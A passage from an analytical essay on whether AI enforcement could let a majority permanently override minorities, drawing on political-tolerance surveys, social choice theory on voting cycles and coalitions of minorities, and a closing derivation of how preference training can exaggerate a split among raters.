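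Regular elections also give less protection against a solid majority than against a dictator, because the majority can win them honestly. Goldstein and Salib cite a theory that leaders who need the support of just over half the voters will mostly provide goods that everyone can use, such as roads and education. A minority would benefit from the roads, but the theory gives a leader no reason to protect that minority's religious schools if most voters want them closed. Only rights and other limits on the majority could protect the schools, and those limits would have to withstand a majority that no longer needed human police officers or officials to enforce its decisions.

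This weakness gives minorities a reason to want the AI-backed agreements that Goldstein and Salib consider unattractive. A religious community in their kind of democracy may have legal rights, but a large enough majority can usually repeal them. Like the poor in the revolution model, the community cannot trust a promise that the other side may later withdraw. A guarantee enforced by AI could be worth more to it than any ordinary law. But the majority might refuse to grant one, and if it agreed, everyone would have to trust the AI to interpret the guarantee correctly.

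Members of a majority also have a selfish reason not to make their rules permanent, since they may change their minds or be outvoted on another issue. But temporary majorities have made lasting rules before. The selfish reason for restraint is weakest when the rules burden only a group that the majority's members dislike and never expect to join.

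## How far majorities tolerate groups they dislike

Condition 2 of the permanent-majority scenario is that the majority wants to override the minority, or accepts doing so. Researchers have gathered evidence on this since the 1950s by asking people whether groups they dislike should be free to speak, teach, publish and run for office. Nearly everyone approves of these freedoms in general, but support drops, often below half, when the question names a group or an opinion that many respondents find offensive.

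### Principles and applications

Many political theorists once assumed that a democracy needs almost all its citizens to agree on its basic principles. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested this claim by interviewing a random 1 percent of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. The choice of towns favoured the claim, because the samples contained unusually many educated people.

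The voters first heard five general statements. The two about minorities were that the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions and that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with each of the five. The interviewers then read out ten statements that applied the same principles to particular cases. The table shows whether most voters in each town granted or refused each right at stake.

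| Right | Ann Arbor | Tallahassee |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly informed citizens may vote in a city referendum | Granted | Refused |
| People who pay no tax may vote on tax-funded projects | Refused | Refused |
| A Black person elected mayor may take office | Granted | Granted |
| A Communist elected mayor may take office | Refused | Refused |
| A doctors' association may organize a bloc vote | Refused | Refused |
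| Anyone may give a speech against churches and religion | Granted | Granted |
| Anyone may give a speech for state ownership of big industries | Granted | Granted |
| A Communist may give a speech for Communism | Granted | Refused |
| A Black person may run for mayor | Granted | Granted |
| A Communist may run for mayor | Refused | Refused |

Agreement did not reach 90 percent in either town on any of the ten questions. On six, opinion in both towns was closer to an even split than to unanimity. The Communist in these questions was only giving a speech, standing for election or taking up an office he had legally won, none of which was secret or violent. Prothro and Grigg inferred that people who refused him these rights were expressing hostility to Communism, since they supported free speech in general. He would have been denied the same rights whatever their motive.

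Majorities sometimes exclude people they don't hate. Few people hate citizens who pay no tax, but majorities in both towns would have barred them from voting in some referendums. Among highly educated voters, 75.8 percent in Ann Arbor and 81.5 percent in Tallahassee would have done so. These voters had probably just agreed that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. A majority can override a minority because it thinks the exclusion is fair, and may not notice any conflict with its principles.

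Two towns in the late 1950s cannot represent a whole country, but national research had similar results. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed Americans in 1954, at the height of the fear of Communism, and found many unwilling to respect the rights of communists, socialists and atheists (*Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties*, 1955). Bobo and Licari (1989) credit him with the first baseline figures for the American population and with showing that tolerance depended heavily on education.

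If so many citizens rejected the principles in practice, something else had to be protecting unpopular groups. Early researchers argued that political leaders and educated people upheld democratic norms for everyone else, according to Mutz's *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* (2024), which traces the idea to McClosky's *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964). Prothro and Grigg had found only partial support for this. Highly educated people gave more democratic answers than others on every question, but on half of the questions they were still closer to an even split than to agreement.

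### Did Americans become more tolerant?

In the 1970s, the General Social Survey, a regular national survey run by the research organization NORC, began repeating Stouffer's questions. One set asks whether "somebody who is against all churches and religion" should be allowed to make a speech in the respondent's community, whether he should be allowed to teach in a college, and whether the public library should remove his book. Over the years, far more people came to defend the rights of atheists, communists and homosexuals, and several researchers concluded that Americans had become much more tolerant.

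John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus thought this conclusion rested on a mistaken definition of tolerance. In *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (1979), they argued that people can tolerate only what they object to, so someone who has nothing against atheists shows no tolerance by letting one speak.

Suppose that 80 people in 100 dislike communists, and 20 of those 80 would still let a communist speak. The 20 people who have no objection to communists would too, which makes 40 in all. A generation later, only 40 people dislike communists, and 10 of them would let one speak, as would the 60 who have no objection. A survey would show support rising from 40 to 70 percent, even though the share among people who dislike communists stayed at one in four.

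Sullivan and his co-authors therefore let respondents choose the target. Interviewers gave them a list of ten groups: socialists, fascists, communists, the Ku Klux Klan, the John Birch Society (a far-right organization), the Black Panthers, the Symbionese Liberation Army, atheists, and campaigners for and against abortion. Respondents picked the group they liked least, or named another they liked even less, and then answered questions about that group's rights. In their 1982 book, the researchers defined tolerance as a willingness to permit the expression of ideas or interests one opposes, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tolerance, Political*.

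With this least-liked-group method, they found little change in tolerance between the 1950s and the 1970s. Americans had become more tolerant of communists, socialists and atheists, but new targets had taken their place. Their evidence for the 1950s is indirect, because nobody had asked Stouffer's respondents to name the group they liked least. They had to assume that communists, socialists and atheists were more or less the main targets in 1954, and used Stouffer's answers about those groups instead.

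The list of groups also affects the result. Mutz points out that the Black Panthers and the Symbionese Liberation Army had recently used violence when the researchers asked about them. A person who would ban a rally by an armed group might let any peaceful group hold one. The method could therefore make people look less tolerant of opinions than they were.

Since then, the two methods have produced conflicting accounts of whether intolerance has declined. Heterodox Academy, an organization that promotes open debate in universities, lists one series of studies that finds a steady decline since the 1950s and another that finds that the decline is an illusion. The second series tends to use the least-liked method. The older questions still measure something important to minorities. An American atheist is better off if the neighbours have stopped disliking atheists, even if they have become no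 better at tolerating people they do dislike. But this change doesn't protect whichever group the majority comes to dislike next.

### When people dislike different groups

Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus were fairly hopeful despite widespread intolerance. They argued that when people's hostility is spread across many groups, which they called pluralistic intolerance, no majority forms against any one group. Suppose 100 voters each name the group they like least, and each of ten groups is named by ten voters. If people would ban only the group they named, every proposed ban loses by 90 votes to 10.

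They took the idea from James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, who wrote in *The Federalist* that civil rights would be safest where there were many competing interests, just as religious rights were safest where there were many sects. In their own data, hostility was spread across the political spectrum. When respondents named two disliked groups, 40 percent of liberals and 29 percent of conservatives chose one from the left and one from the right. In one category near the middle of the spectrum, 53 percent did.

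In a memo to a colleague at the American Jewish Committee, Himmelfarb (1979) listed the article's most striking conclusions. One was that scattered intolerance threatens democracy less than concentrated intolerance would. Another, less reassuring for an organization that represented a minority, was that more education might not make people as tolerant as the Committee had hoped.

The protection weakens if people would silence several groups, not only the one they like least. *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* (1986) found that people who supported repression of left-wing groups also supported repression of right-wing groups. In the example with ten groups, suppose each of the 100 voters would ban six of them. If those votes are spread evenly, each ban gets 60 votes and all ten pass. If voters were asked only which group they liked least, ten would still name each group, and the population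 would look as safely divided as before.

Hostility can also converge on one target. Sullivan and his co-authors warned that, in the right circumstances, leaders could focus and mobilize these attitudes, as they had against communists in the 1950s. That danger was temporary, because by the late 1970s hostility to communists had faded enough for other groups to replace them as targets. A majority that could make its rules permanent would need to agree on a target only once, because the rules would remain even after its hostility faded.

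Scattered intolerance matters even less when suppression does not need a majority. If several governments, employers or online platforms can each silence the people they dislike, many groups may suffer a serious loss of freedom at the same time, though not through majority rule.

### After the Floyd protests

Mutz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, used the least-liked method in four rounds of a national survey between February 2020 and October 2022. The period included the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, the protests that followed, and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Between 2,601 and 4,124 people answered the tolerance questions in each round, and 2,233 took part in all four.

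Respondents chose one group from a list of 18, nine on the left and nine on the right, and answered six questions about its rights. Four questions resembled those in the General Social Survey. The other two asked whether the government should be allowed to monitor the group's email and social media accounts, and whether it should require social media companies to censor the group's posts. People who opposed a group's rights on one question tended to oppose them on the others, so attitudes to digital surveillance and censorship seem to be part of the same general outlook as attitudes to speeches and rallies.

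The targets were spread much less evenly than the theory of pluralistic intolerance requires. This table shows the percentage of each party's supporters who chose each type of group in October 2022. The racist groups, which include the Ku Klux Klan and white supremacists, are also counted in the right-leaning total.

| | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Racist group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 8 | 92 | 65 |
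| Independents | 26 | 74 | 51 |
| Republicans | 59 | 41 | 30 |
| Everyone | 28 | 72 | 50 |

By April 2021, 57 percent of all respondents chose a racist group as the one they liked least, so a majority of Americans shared at least a type of target. Not all of them would have silenced such a group, because some people defend the rights of even the group they like least. Hostility to racist groups is also an awkward example of majority tyranny, because many people who want to restrict these groups hope to protect Black Americans and other minorities from them.

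Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Morris Levy argued in 2022 that Americans were becoming more tolerant in general but making an exception for racist speech. Mutz found evidence that the exception might be spreading. Democrats were less tolerant than independents whether or not the group they chose was racist. Republicans were more tolerant than independents of racist groups but less tolerant of other groups. She suggests that once people make an exception for one group, they may find it easier to make others. Her surveys cover less than three years, so they cannot show whether the first exception caused the later ones.

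She also disputes that scattered intolerance is safe. When Democrats want to silence the right and Republicans want to silence the left, neither party has leaders who defend everyone's rights. Independents are the most tolerant, but no prominent politicians speak for them. If leaders once protected unpopular groups from public opinion, as the 1960s researchers believed, partisan hostility could remove that protection without creating a majority against any single group.

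On education, Mutz's results are more encouraging than those of Sullivan and his co-authors, who concluded that the link between education and tolerance became much weaker once people could choose their own target groups. Mutz found that graduates were more tolerant in every round, whether they disliked the left or the right and whether or not their chosen group was racist.

### Free speech in 33 countries

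International surveys show the same gap between principle and practice. Pew Research Center reported in *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (2025) that a median of 59 percent across 35 countries thought it very important that people can say what they want without censorship. Pew did not ask about any particular group or opinion in that question.

*Who Cares about Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2021) reports a February 2021 survey of 33 countries (with an average of 1,500 respondents in each, according to Reason magazine). In the median country, 94 percent considered it important that people could say what they want. Respondents then said whether people should be able to make certain statements publicly or whether the government should be able to prevent them "in some circumstances". A median of 90 percent would allow criticism of the government, 61 percent would allow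 statements that offended their own religion or beliefs, and 43 percent would allow those that offended minority groups.

Even where the last figure is low, it does not show that majorities want to override anyone, because people who would stop others from insulting minorities may be trying to protect them. The question about statements in support of homosexual relationships is more relevant to condition 2, because it concerns whether people may publicly defend a minority. The Business Standard's *People want free speech—for themselves* reports that 91 percent of respondents in Denmark and Sweden would allow such statements, compared with 27 percent in Pakistan. According to Reason, majorities in Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia and Tunisia said that governments should be able to prevent them. In these countries, respondents' hostility was concentrated on one group.

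People might interpret "in some circumstances" very differently. One might think of a ban on all public discussion and another of a rule for school lessons. The answers show that people accept some power to restrict speech, but not how far they want a government to use it.

Countries with more public support for free speech also tend to have more freedom of expression. The correlation across the 33 countries is 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hungary and Venezuela were large exceptions, with some of the strongest public support for free speech but governments that allowed relatively little of it. Kenya, Nigeria and Tunisia were exceptions in the other direction, with more freedom than public opinion would suggest. The freedom people have can therefore differ from what the majority wants, because rulers may suppress dissent that most citizens would permit, or institutions may protect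 speech that most citizens dislike.

The think tank behind this research repeated the survey in October 2024. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, puts the sample at about 52,000 people, again in 33 countries. The Future of Free Speech (2025) reports that tolerance of sensitive statements stayed stable in most countries on most issues. But people in India, Lebanon, South Africa, the United States and Mexico, among other countries, became more willing to let governments prevent statements approving of homosexual relationships.

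Between 2015 and 2021, Poles and Israelis became more willing to allow statements that offended their own religion, but by 2024 they had become less willing again. If nobody could undo the arrangement (condition 6), the timing of such swings would be very important, because a rule that a majority made permanent in 2021 might differ from one it made permanent in 2024.

### The fall among young Americans

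The United States had the third-largest drop in overall support, behind Japan and Israel. In Techdirt's *From Defenders To Skeptics*, Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, describes the change among Americans aged 18 to 34. The share who would allow people to insult the American flag fell from 71 percent in 2021 to 43 percent in 2024. Support for allowing statements that offend religious beliefs fell from 71 to 57 percent.

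The share of young Americans who would allow statements that offend minority groups fell from 59 percent in Skaaning and Krishnarajan's survey to 47 percent in 2024. Among the oldest Americans it hardly changed, going from 69 to 70 percent. Young people's support for allowing speech in favour of homosexual relationships was 79 percent in 2021. Techdirt reports that it fell by 20 percentage points, which would leave it at about 59 percent.

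No single political explanation fits all of these changes. A desire to protect minorities could explain the fall in support for speech that offends them, but not why young people also became less willing to allow speech in favour of homosexual relationships. Mchangama suggests that some young Americans have moved to the right. Different people may have become less tolerant of different kinds of speech, in which case the figures would reflect a general decline in tolerance for offensive opinions rather than a single majority opposed to one group.

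Two surveys also can't separate the effect of being young from the effect of belonging to a particular generation. Mchangama leaves open whether today's young people will become more tolerant as they age. Support for allowing criticism of government policy remained high among all Americans, at 88 percent in 2021 and 89 percent in 2024. People who want to protect the flag from insults may still object strongly to a government that silences its critics.

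In the 2024 survey, most people were sceptical of using generative AI to create offensive content, and many supported restrictions by governments and technology companies. Mchangama told the journalist Latham that far fewer Americans would accept an insult to the flag if somebody had made it with AI. People may therefore accept limits on AI output that they would reject for human speakers. If a minority came to rely on AI to write, translate and publish its arguments, such limits could matter almost as much as limits on its own speech.

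### From answers to actions

In Tallahassee, 42.0 percent of Prothro and Grigg's respondents said a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg thought many people were too apathetic to act on their undemocratic opinions, and that those with the most undemocratic opinions were usually the least likely to act. But they added that leaders might have been able to stir up trouble, as leaders did in Little Rock, Arkansas, when its schools began to desegregate.

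If apathy protected the candidate, making suppression easier could have removed that protection. His opponents could have approved a ban and left an automated system to enforce it, without having to threaten him or march to city hall. But Prothro and Grigg also took seriously the view that democracy depends more on habits of behaviour than on agreement about principles. White residents who disliked the candidate may have been used to letting legal candidates run, and that habit could survive even if a ban took very little effort. Their survey does not separate apathy from habit, so it cannot show what the 42 percent would have done with better tools.

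Suppressing a group has long taken ordinary voters little effort, because they can vote for a ban and leave the police and courts to enforce it. Unpopular groups have often been safe because nobody put their rights to a vote, or because a court would have struck down the result. Easier enforcement does not remove these obstacles by itself. They would matter much less if, as in Cederborg's thought experiment, an AI consulted everyone's preferences directly and acted on even the weakest ones.

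Surveys can make people look more tolerant than they are. Skaaning and Krishnarajan checked for this with list experiments. In the usual design, one group of respondents sees a short list of statements and says only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has had to admit it. In many countries, the list experiments found that fewer people cared strongly about the right to criticize the government than direct questions had suggested.

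Direct answers can also understate tolerance. In Russia, Britain, Turkey and several other countries, people were more willing to allow criticism of their own religion than they admitted when asked directly. Perhaps they felt they ought to defend their faith in front of an interviewer. Opinions on regulating social media also changed depending on whether the question mentioned fake news or the repression of free speech. A government could use this to build support for a crackdown by choosing how to describe it.

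Most survey questions also don't mention that a power to silence one group might later be used against the respondent's own, or that a rule might last for centuries. People who considered these risks might become more cautious, or less cautious if they believed that the target was dangerous and that this was their only chance to stop it.

The evidence therefore supports the weaker version of condition 2 better than the stronger one. Majorities have often been willing to accept restrictions on particular groups, sometimes without much hatred, and their support for general principles does not reliably stop them. So it may matter a great deal whether people choose abstract rules for AI systems or decide case by case. But none of these surveys measured whether people would like to see a disliked group suffer, as the majority does in Cederborg's example, or would exclude it from public life for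 good. A shared dislike also does not unite a majority on other issues. Many of the Democrats and Republicans who named a racist group as the one they liked least would have voted against each other on almost everything else.

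## Why majorities break up, and when they do not

Many political scientists have found it reassuring that voters disagree so much. They see a majority in a large society as an alliance of groups that want different things, and any group may leave for a better offer. If they are right, condition 1 (that one majority agrees across many issues and stays together) will rarely hold for long.

### Madison's large republic

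James Madison published the classic version of this argument, *Federalist No. 10*, in November 1787, during the campaign to ratify the American constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens "united and actuated by some common impulse of passion, or of interest" that conflicts with other people's rights or with the community's lasting interests. A faction could be a minority or a majority, but other voters can defeat only a minority faction at the polls.

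Madison observed that nobody may judge his own lawsuit, yet legislators regularly do something similar. *Federalist 10* lists landed, manufacturing, mercantile and moneyed interests, and treats many laws as verdicts in disputes between such groups. The legislators who vote on these laws are also parties to the disputes.

Madison's remedy was a large republic. A small society contains few groups, so one of them may well be a majority. A large society contains many, so a majority of its citizens are less likely to share a motive for violating the rights of the rest. Even if they did, they would be scattered over a wide territory and would find it hard to learn how many they were and to act together.

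Modern communications have made it easier for the members of a majority to find one another and organize. With an AI like the one in Cederborg's thought experiment, they would not need to do either. Only the variety of interests would still protect minorities in the way Madison hoped.

### How an alliance can save a minority

In a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, 30 belong to a religious community with its own schools, 30 are farmers who want cheap water at public expense, and 40 are townspeople. Everyone outside the religious community would rather close its schools, and everyone except the farmers opposes paying for the water. On each issue taken alone, the vote is 70 to 30.

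The community cares more about its schools than about the cost of water, and the farmers care more about water than about the schools. Each group therefore ranks three possible programmes like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community (30) | Open schools, cheap water | Neither | Cheap water only |
| Farmers (30) | Cheap water only | Open schools, cheap water | Neither |
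| Townspeople (40) | Neither | Cheap water only | Open schools, cheap water |

Open schools with cheap water beats "neither" by 60 to 40, because the community and the farmers vote together. "Neither" beats cheap water alone by 70 to 30, and cheap water alone beats open schools with cheap water by 70 to 30. These preferences form a cycle, so none of the three programmes is a Condorcet winner. Adding the remaining combination, open schools without cheap water, would not produce a Condorcet winner, because it loses to "neither" by 70 to 30.

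The community can keep its schools even though 70 voters in 100 would close them. The economist Anthony Downs called this kind of alliance a coalition of minorities. The alliance is not secure, because the farmers would do even better by abandoning the community, and the townspeople would gladly help them. But any replacement would also have a member whom somebody could tempt away.

If the farmers wanted the schools closed more than they wanted cheap water, they would prefer "neither" to the alliance's programme. "Neither" would then beat every other combination, and the community would lose its schools. Trading votes therefore protects a minority best when the majority's hostility is weak. Cederborg's 51 were only weakly hostile, but they agreed about everything else, so the minority had nothing to trade.

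### From one vote to almost anywhere

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey treats each policy as a point in a space with several dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the strictness of religious laws. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. According to the online explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, McKelvey found that if no policy is safe from defeat by another, then all policies belong to one cycle, so a suitable series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

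In a simple example, three regions vote on a budget, with one vote and 30 million dollars each to start. Each region cares only about its own money and accepts any increase without looking ahead.

| Proposal | North | South | West | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First change | 0 | 45 | 45 | South, West |
| Second change | 40 | 50 | 0 | North, South |
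| Third change | 50 | 0 | 10 | North, West |
| Fourth change | 0 | 10 | 20 | South, West |

Every change passes by two votes to one, yet all three regions end up with less than they started with. The remaining 60 million has gone to waste.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. The theorem covers outcomes that everybody considers worse than some alternative, like the one in the last row. It assumes that a small change in policy makes only a small difference to how much a person likes it, and that no two people's preferences coincide over even a small region of the policy space. The second assumption excludes solid majorities, so the theorem can't prove that they don't exist.

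Somebody also has to choose the proposals, and voters have to approve them without foreseeing where they lead. Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to steer majority votes towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible procedures will probably produce policies near the centre. This makes disasters such as the fourth change less likely. But a policy near the centre may still close the schools of a religious community whose views are far from everyone else's.

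William Riker, another political scientist, drew a more radical conclusion from this line of research. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes his argument that populism, the idea that government must carry out the popular will as votes reveal it, fails "merely because it is empty". If the result depends on which options people vote on and in what order, counting votes may not reveal any popular will.

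Riker's conclusion would undermine part of the permanent-majority scenario. An AI told to enforce the majority's will on the schools and the water could find a majority against each programme. Somebody would have to decide which comparison counted, and that person would have more power than any of the three groups. The outcome might still be permanent and oppressive, but it would be closer to Mill's fear of a small group that is accepted as the majority.

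### Why losers keep playing

Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, often treated cycles as a defect of majority rule. In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Miller (1983) noticed that pluralists, political scientists who describe democracy as competition among many groups, had praised much the same patterns of opinion that produce cycles. When people disagree along many different lines, social choice theory predicts unstable decisions, while pluralist theory predicts a stable political system.

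Nicholas Miller suggested that both predictions could be right, because unstable decisions may help to keep the system stable. A losing group has a reason to keep campaigning if it might later split the winners. Tocqueville had made a similar point about American parties, which accepted defeat because each hoped to be the majority one day. Miller added that a losing group can win by offering some of the winners a better deal, without growing into a majority by itself.

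Miller later proved, in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992), that when majority preferences form a cycle, nobody loses every one-on-one vote. If one person did lose every vote, the majority's ranking of the options would be the exact reverse of that person's. A consistent person's ranking does not go in circles, so its reverse does not either. In the schools example, each of the three groups wins two of the three contests.

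Even without a cycle, there need not be anyone who always loses. If opinions lie along a single line, such as from lenient to harsh, the middle voter's favourite option wins and majority preferences do not form a cycle. Miller showed that a person can then lose every vote only if their favourite is at one end of the line and more than half of the voters favour the opposite end. Cederborg's 51 are such a majority, since their first choice is the harshest option available. If the middle voter preferred something less harsh, the minority would still suffer, but it would win any vote between that option and a harsher one.

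Miller's theorem sets a low standard for protection, because a group can win some votes and still lose on everything it cares about most. Miller therefore also considered how many issues each person wins. If ten issues each divide the population 60 to 40 and views on them are unrelated, about 90 people in 100 get their way on four to eight issues, and only one person in 10,000 loses on all ten. If the same 60 people in every 100 form the majority each time, the other 40 always lose. People win an average of six times out of ten in both cases, so average satisfaction would not reveal the difference.

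Even when people's views on different issues are unrelated, about 17 people in 100 lose on six or more of the ten issues. They are unlucky, not part of a persistent minority, and most of them would do better on the next ten.

### How often do majorities go in circles?

The political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that Riker had misinterpreted them and that real cycles are rare and seldom important. Grofman and Uhlaner had already noted in *Metapreferences and reasons for stability* that cycles should be common in theory but that observers almost never find them. Feld and Grofman had agreed in *Partial single peakedness* that cycles are very rare in observed decisions, though some may go undetected.

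Ranked ballots make cycles easier to detect because they show which of any two candidates a voter prefers. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) searched several large collections of ballots for Condorcet winners.

| Type of vote | Number of votes held | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian elections | 328 | 0 |
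| Internet polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections, less than 1 percent, lacked a Condorcet winner. Ties could account for some of these cases, and probably for many of the internet polls without one. The polls that did have a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots for about nine options.

Both American exceptions were true cycles, and each depended on a narrow margin. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 of the voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had preferred him instead, he would have beaten both rivals. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis with roughly 10,000 voters, one of the head-to-head margins in the cycle was only 15 votes, so eight voters could have ended the cycle by reversing their preference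 between those two candidates.

Cycles are more common in some other kinds of data. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wide variety of rankings, including results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France. In 86 percent of cases, one option beat all the others, and in another 8 percent at least one option lost to none. In the remaining 6 percent or so, every option lost to at least one other. For rankings of cities, that share was about 35 percent.

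The election results are strong evidence against the idea that majority preferences constantly cycle when voters choose among a handful of candidates. They are weaker evidence about laws, because Oakland's voters were not ranking complete programmes of taxes, schools and water prices, which offer many more opportunities for trading votes. Rare cycles also don't imply that permanent majorities are common, since every election could have a clear winner while the voters who make up the majority change each time.

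Institutions can also hide cycles. If a parliament must vote on the schools and the water separately, the schools close by 70 to 30 and the farmers lose their water by the same margin. The result looks stable, and no record shows that 60 voters would have preferred the opposite on both issues. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast attributed much of legislatures' stability to such rules, which limit what members can propose and when. An AI system that asked people about one issue at a time would have the same effect, and could destroy the bargain that protected the community.

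### Groups that nobody needs

A minority can split the majority only if some members of the majority will bargain with it. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), the legal scholar Lani Guinier described districts where they would not, because white voters formed a bloc and did not need Black support. Elections were held regularly and every vote counted equally, but Black voters lost each time.

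Guinier thought winners should sometimes take turns with losers. She recalled showing her young son a magazine picture of six children choosing a game. Four wanted to play tag and two wanted to play hide-and-seek. He said they would play both, starting with tag.

One of the methods she favoured was cumulative voting, in which people can give several votes to the same candidate. Suppose 100 voters, each with five votes, elect a council of five. A group of 17 can give all 85 of its votes to one candidate. The other 83 voters have 415 votes, too few to give five candidates more than 85 each, so the group is sure of a seat. If the voters filled each seat in a separate majority vote, the 83 could win all five.

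A seat gives a minority a voice and something to bargain with, but it doesn't guarantee partners. The seat's value depends less on the minority's size than on whether other groups need its votes. With 49 farmers, 49 townspeople and a minority of two, either large group could form a majority with the minority's help. If there were 30 farmers and 68 townspeople instead, the townspeople would already have a majority, and the farmers couldn't reach one even with the minority's votes.

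The philosopher Thomas Christiano distinguishes persistent minorities from deliberate tyranny. A majority may try to treat a minority well, but by a standard the minority never shares. Indigenous peoples have often faced this problem. Christiano argues that people have an interest in living in a society that makes sense to them and in correcting the biases of those who make decisions for them. A group that always loses votes cannot do either. On his view, a democracy has less authority over such a group because its equal vote gives it no real share in power.

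### When issues line up

Bargaining between minorities also becomes harder when people's opinions on different issues start to match. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call this ideological sorting in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They argue that when sorting is low, any majority is likely to include members of any minority, which reduces the danger of majority tyranny. For example, a farmer who belongs to the religious community could object from inside the farmers' alliance with the townspeople.

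Miller gives a formula for how sorting affects a coalition of minorities. If opinion divides 60 to 40 on each of two issues, and views on them are unrelated, 36 people in 100 hold the majority view on both, 16 hold the minority view on both, and 48 are mixed. A programme that combined the two minority positions would start with 16 votes. To reach 51, it would need 35 of the 48 mixed voters to care more about the issue on which they are in the minority.

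Now suppose opinions on the two issues have partly aligned, so that 46 people hold both majority views, 26 hold both minority views, and 28 are mixed. The alliance would need 25 of those 28 for a majority, even though each position has as much support as before. Once 51 people hold both majority views, the others cannot outvote them by bargaining over these issues.

Sorting does not always make a majority last. If a country divides into camps of 52 and 48 percent, each united on every issue, the larger camp has a solid majority for the moment, but it would lose power if three people in every hundred changed sides. A 70 to 30 division along religious or ethnic lines could produce the same winners for generations, because people rarely change their religion or ethnicity. Because the narrow majority is easier to remove, it has more to gain from making its rules hard to reverse while it holds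 power.

### A temporary majority and a lasting rule

The argument about shifting alliances has so far depended on new winners being able to repeal what the old ones did. Suppose that in a rainy year the farmers have all the water they need. They join the townspeople, and the two groups vote 70 to 30 to close the community's schools. They also add a clause that automated inspectors will enforce the closure and that reopening the schools will take 80 votes.

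The next year brings a drought. The farmers turn to the community and offer to reopen the schools in return for cheap water. The new alliance has 60 votes, enough to repeal an ordinary law but not this one. Even if only 21 people in 100 still supported the closure, the other 79 could not reverse it. The majority has broken up within a year, as Madison would have expected, but its law remains, and a minority can now keep it in force.

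The variety of interests in a large society can therefore prevent a permanent majority but still allow a temporary majority to make a permanent rule. Condition 1 is stricter than such a rule requires, because the people who make the rule have to agree only on the issue in question and on making the decision hard to undo, and only for long enough to hold the vote. Whether the rule lasts then depends mostly on condition 6, that nobody can reverse the arrangement later.

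People who expect to lose power have often tried something similar. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, traces many limits on majorities to outgoing authoritarian or oligarchic elites who wanted "political insurance" against future elections. Slaveholders in the American South also benefited from such limits. Most of these groups were powerful minorities, but a majority that expected to break up would have the same motive. Earlier rules of this kind depended on later judges and officials to uphold them, and AI enforcement might remove that weakness.

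Since any group may be on the losing side next time, all of them might agree to keep every decision reversible. This agreement would be fragile. In Miller's account, losers keep taking part in politics because they can hope to win later, and a permanent decision ends that hope. A group that suspects its rivals of planning a permanent decision therefore has a reason to impose its own first.

A brief majority can be very dangerous to a small group if the rules it makes are permanent. Suppose a majority has a 2 percent chance each year of forming to ban the group's schools, and always breaks up within a year. If the next majority can lift the ban, the schools will be closed for about one year in every 50. If every ban is permanent, there is a 64 percent chance that the schools will close for good within 50 years.

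## What preference training does with divided opinions

Preference training can make a model's answers far more one-sided than the opinions of its raters. If this happened regularly, AI systems could take on a majority's preferences at full strength (condition 3) without anyone intending it. But the result depends on which answers the raters compare, and an answer that sets out both sides can beat the majority's favourite.

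### From votes to answers

Suppose a developer asks 100 raters to compare two answers about whether the state should close a religious community's schools. Answer A supports closing them and answer B opposes it. Sixty raters prefer A.

The developer first fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores. If p is the share of raters who prefer A, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

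p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which gives r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

A 60–40 split (p = 0.6) gives a gap equal to the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and an 80–20 split gives about 1.39. The scores therefore still reflect how divided the raters were.

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Without any restraint it would give the top-scoring answer every time, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. In the ideal solution, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(score/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the starting model was equally likely to give A and B, the odds of A after training are

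(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

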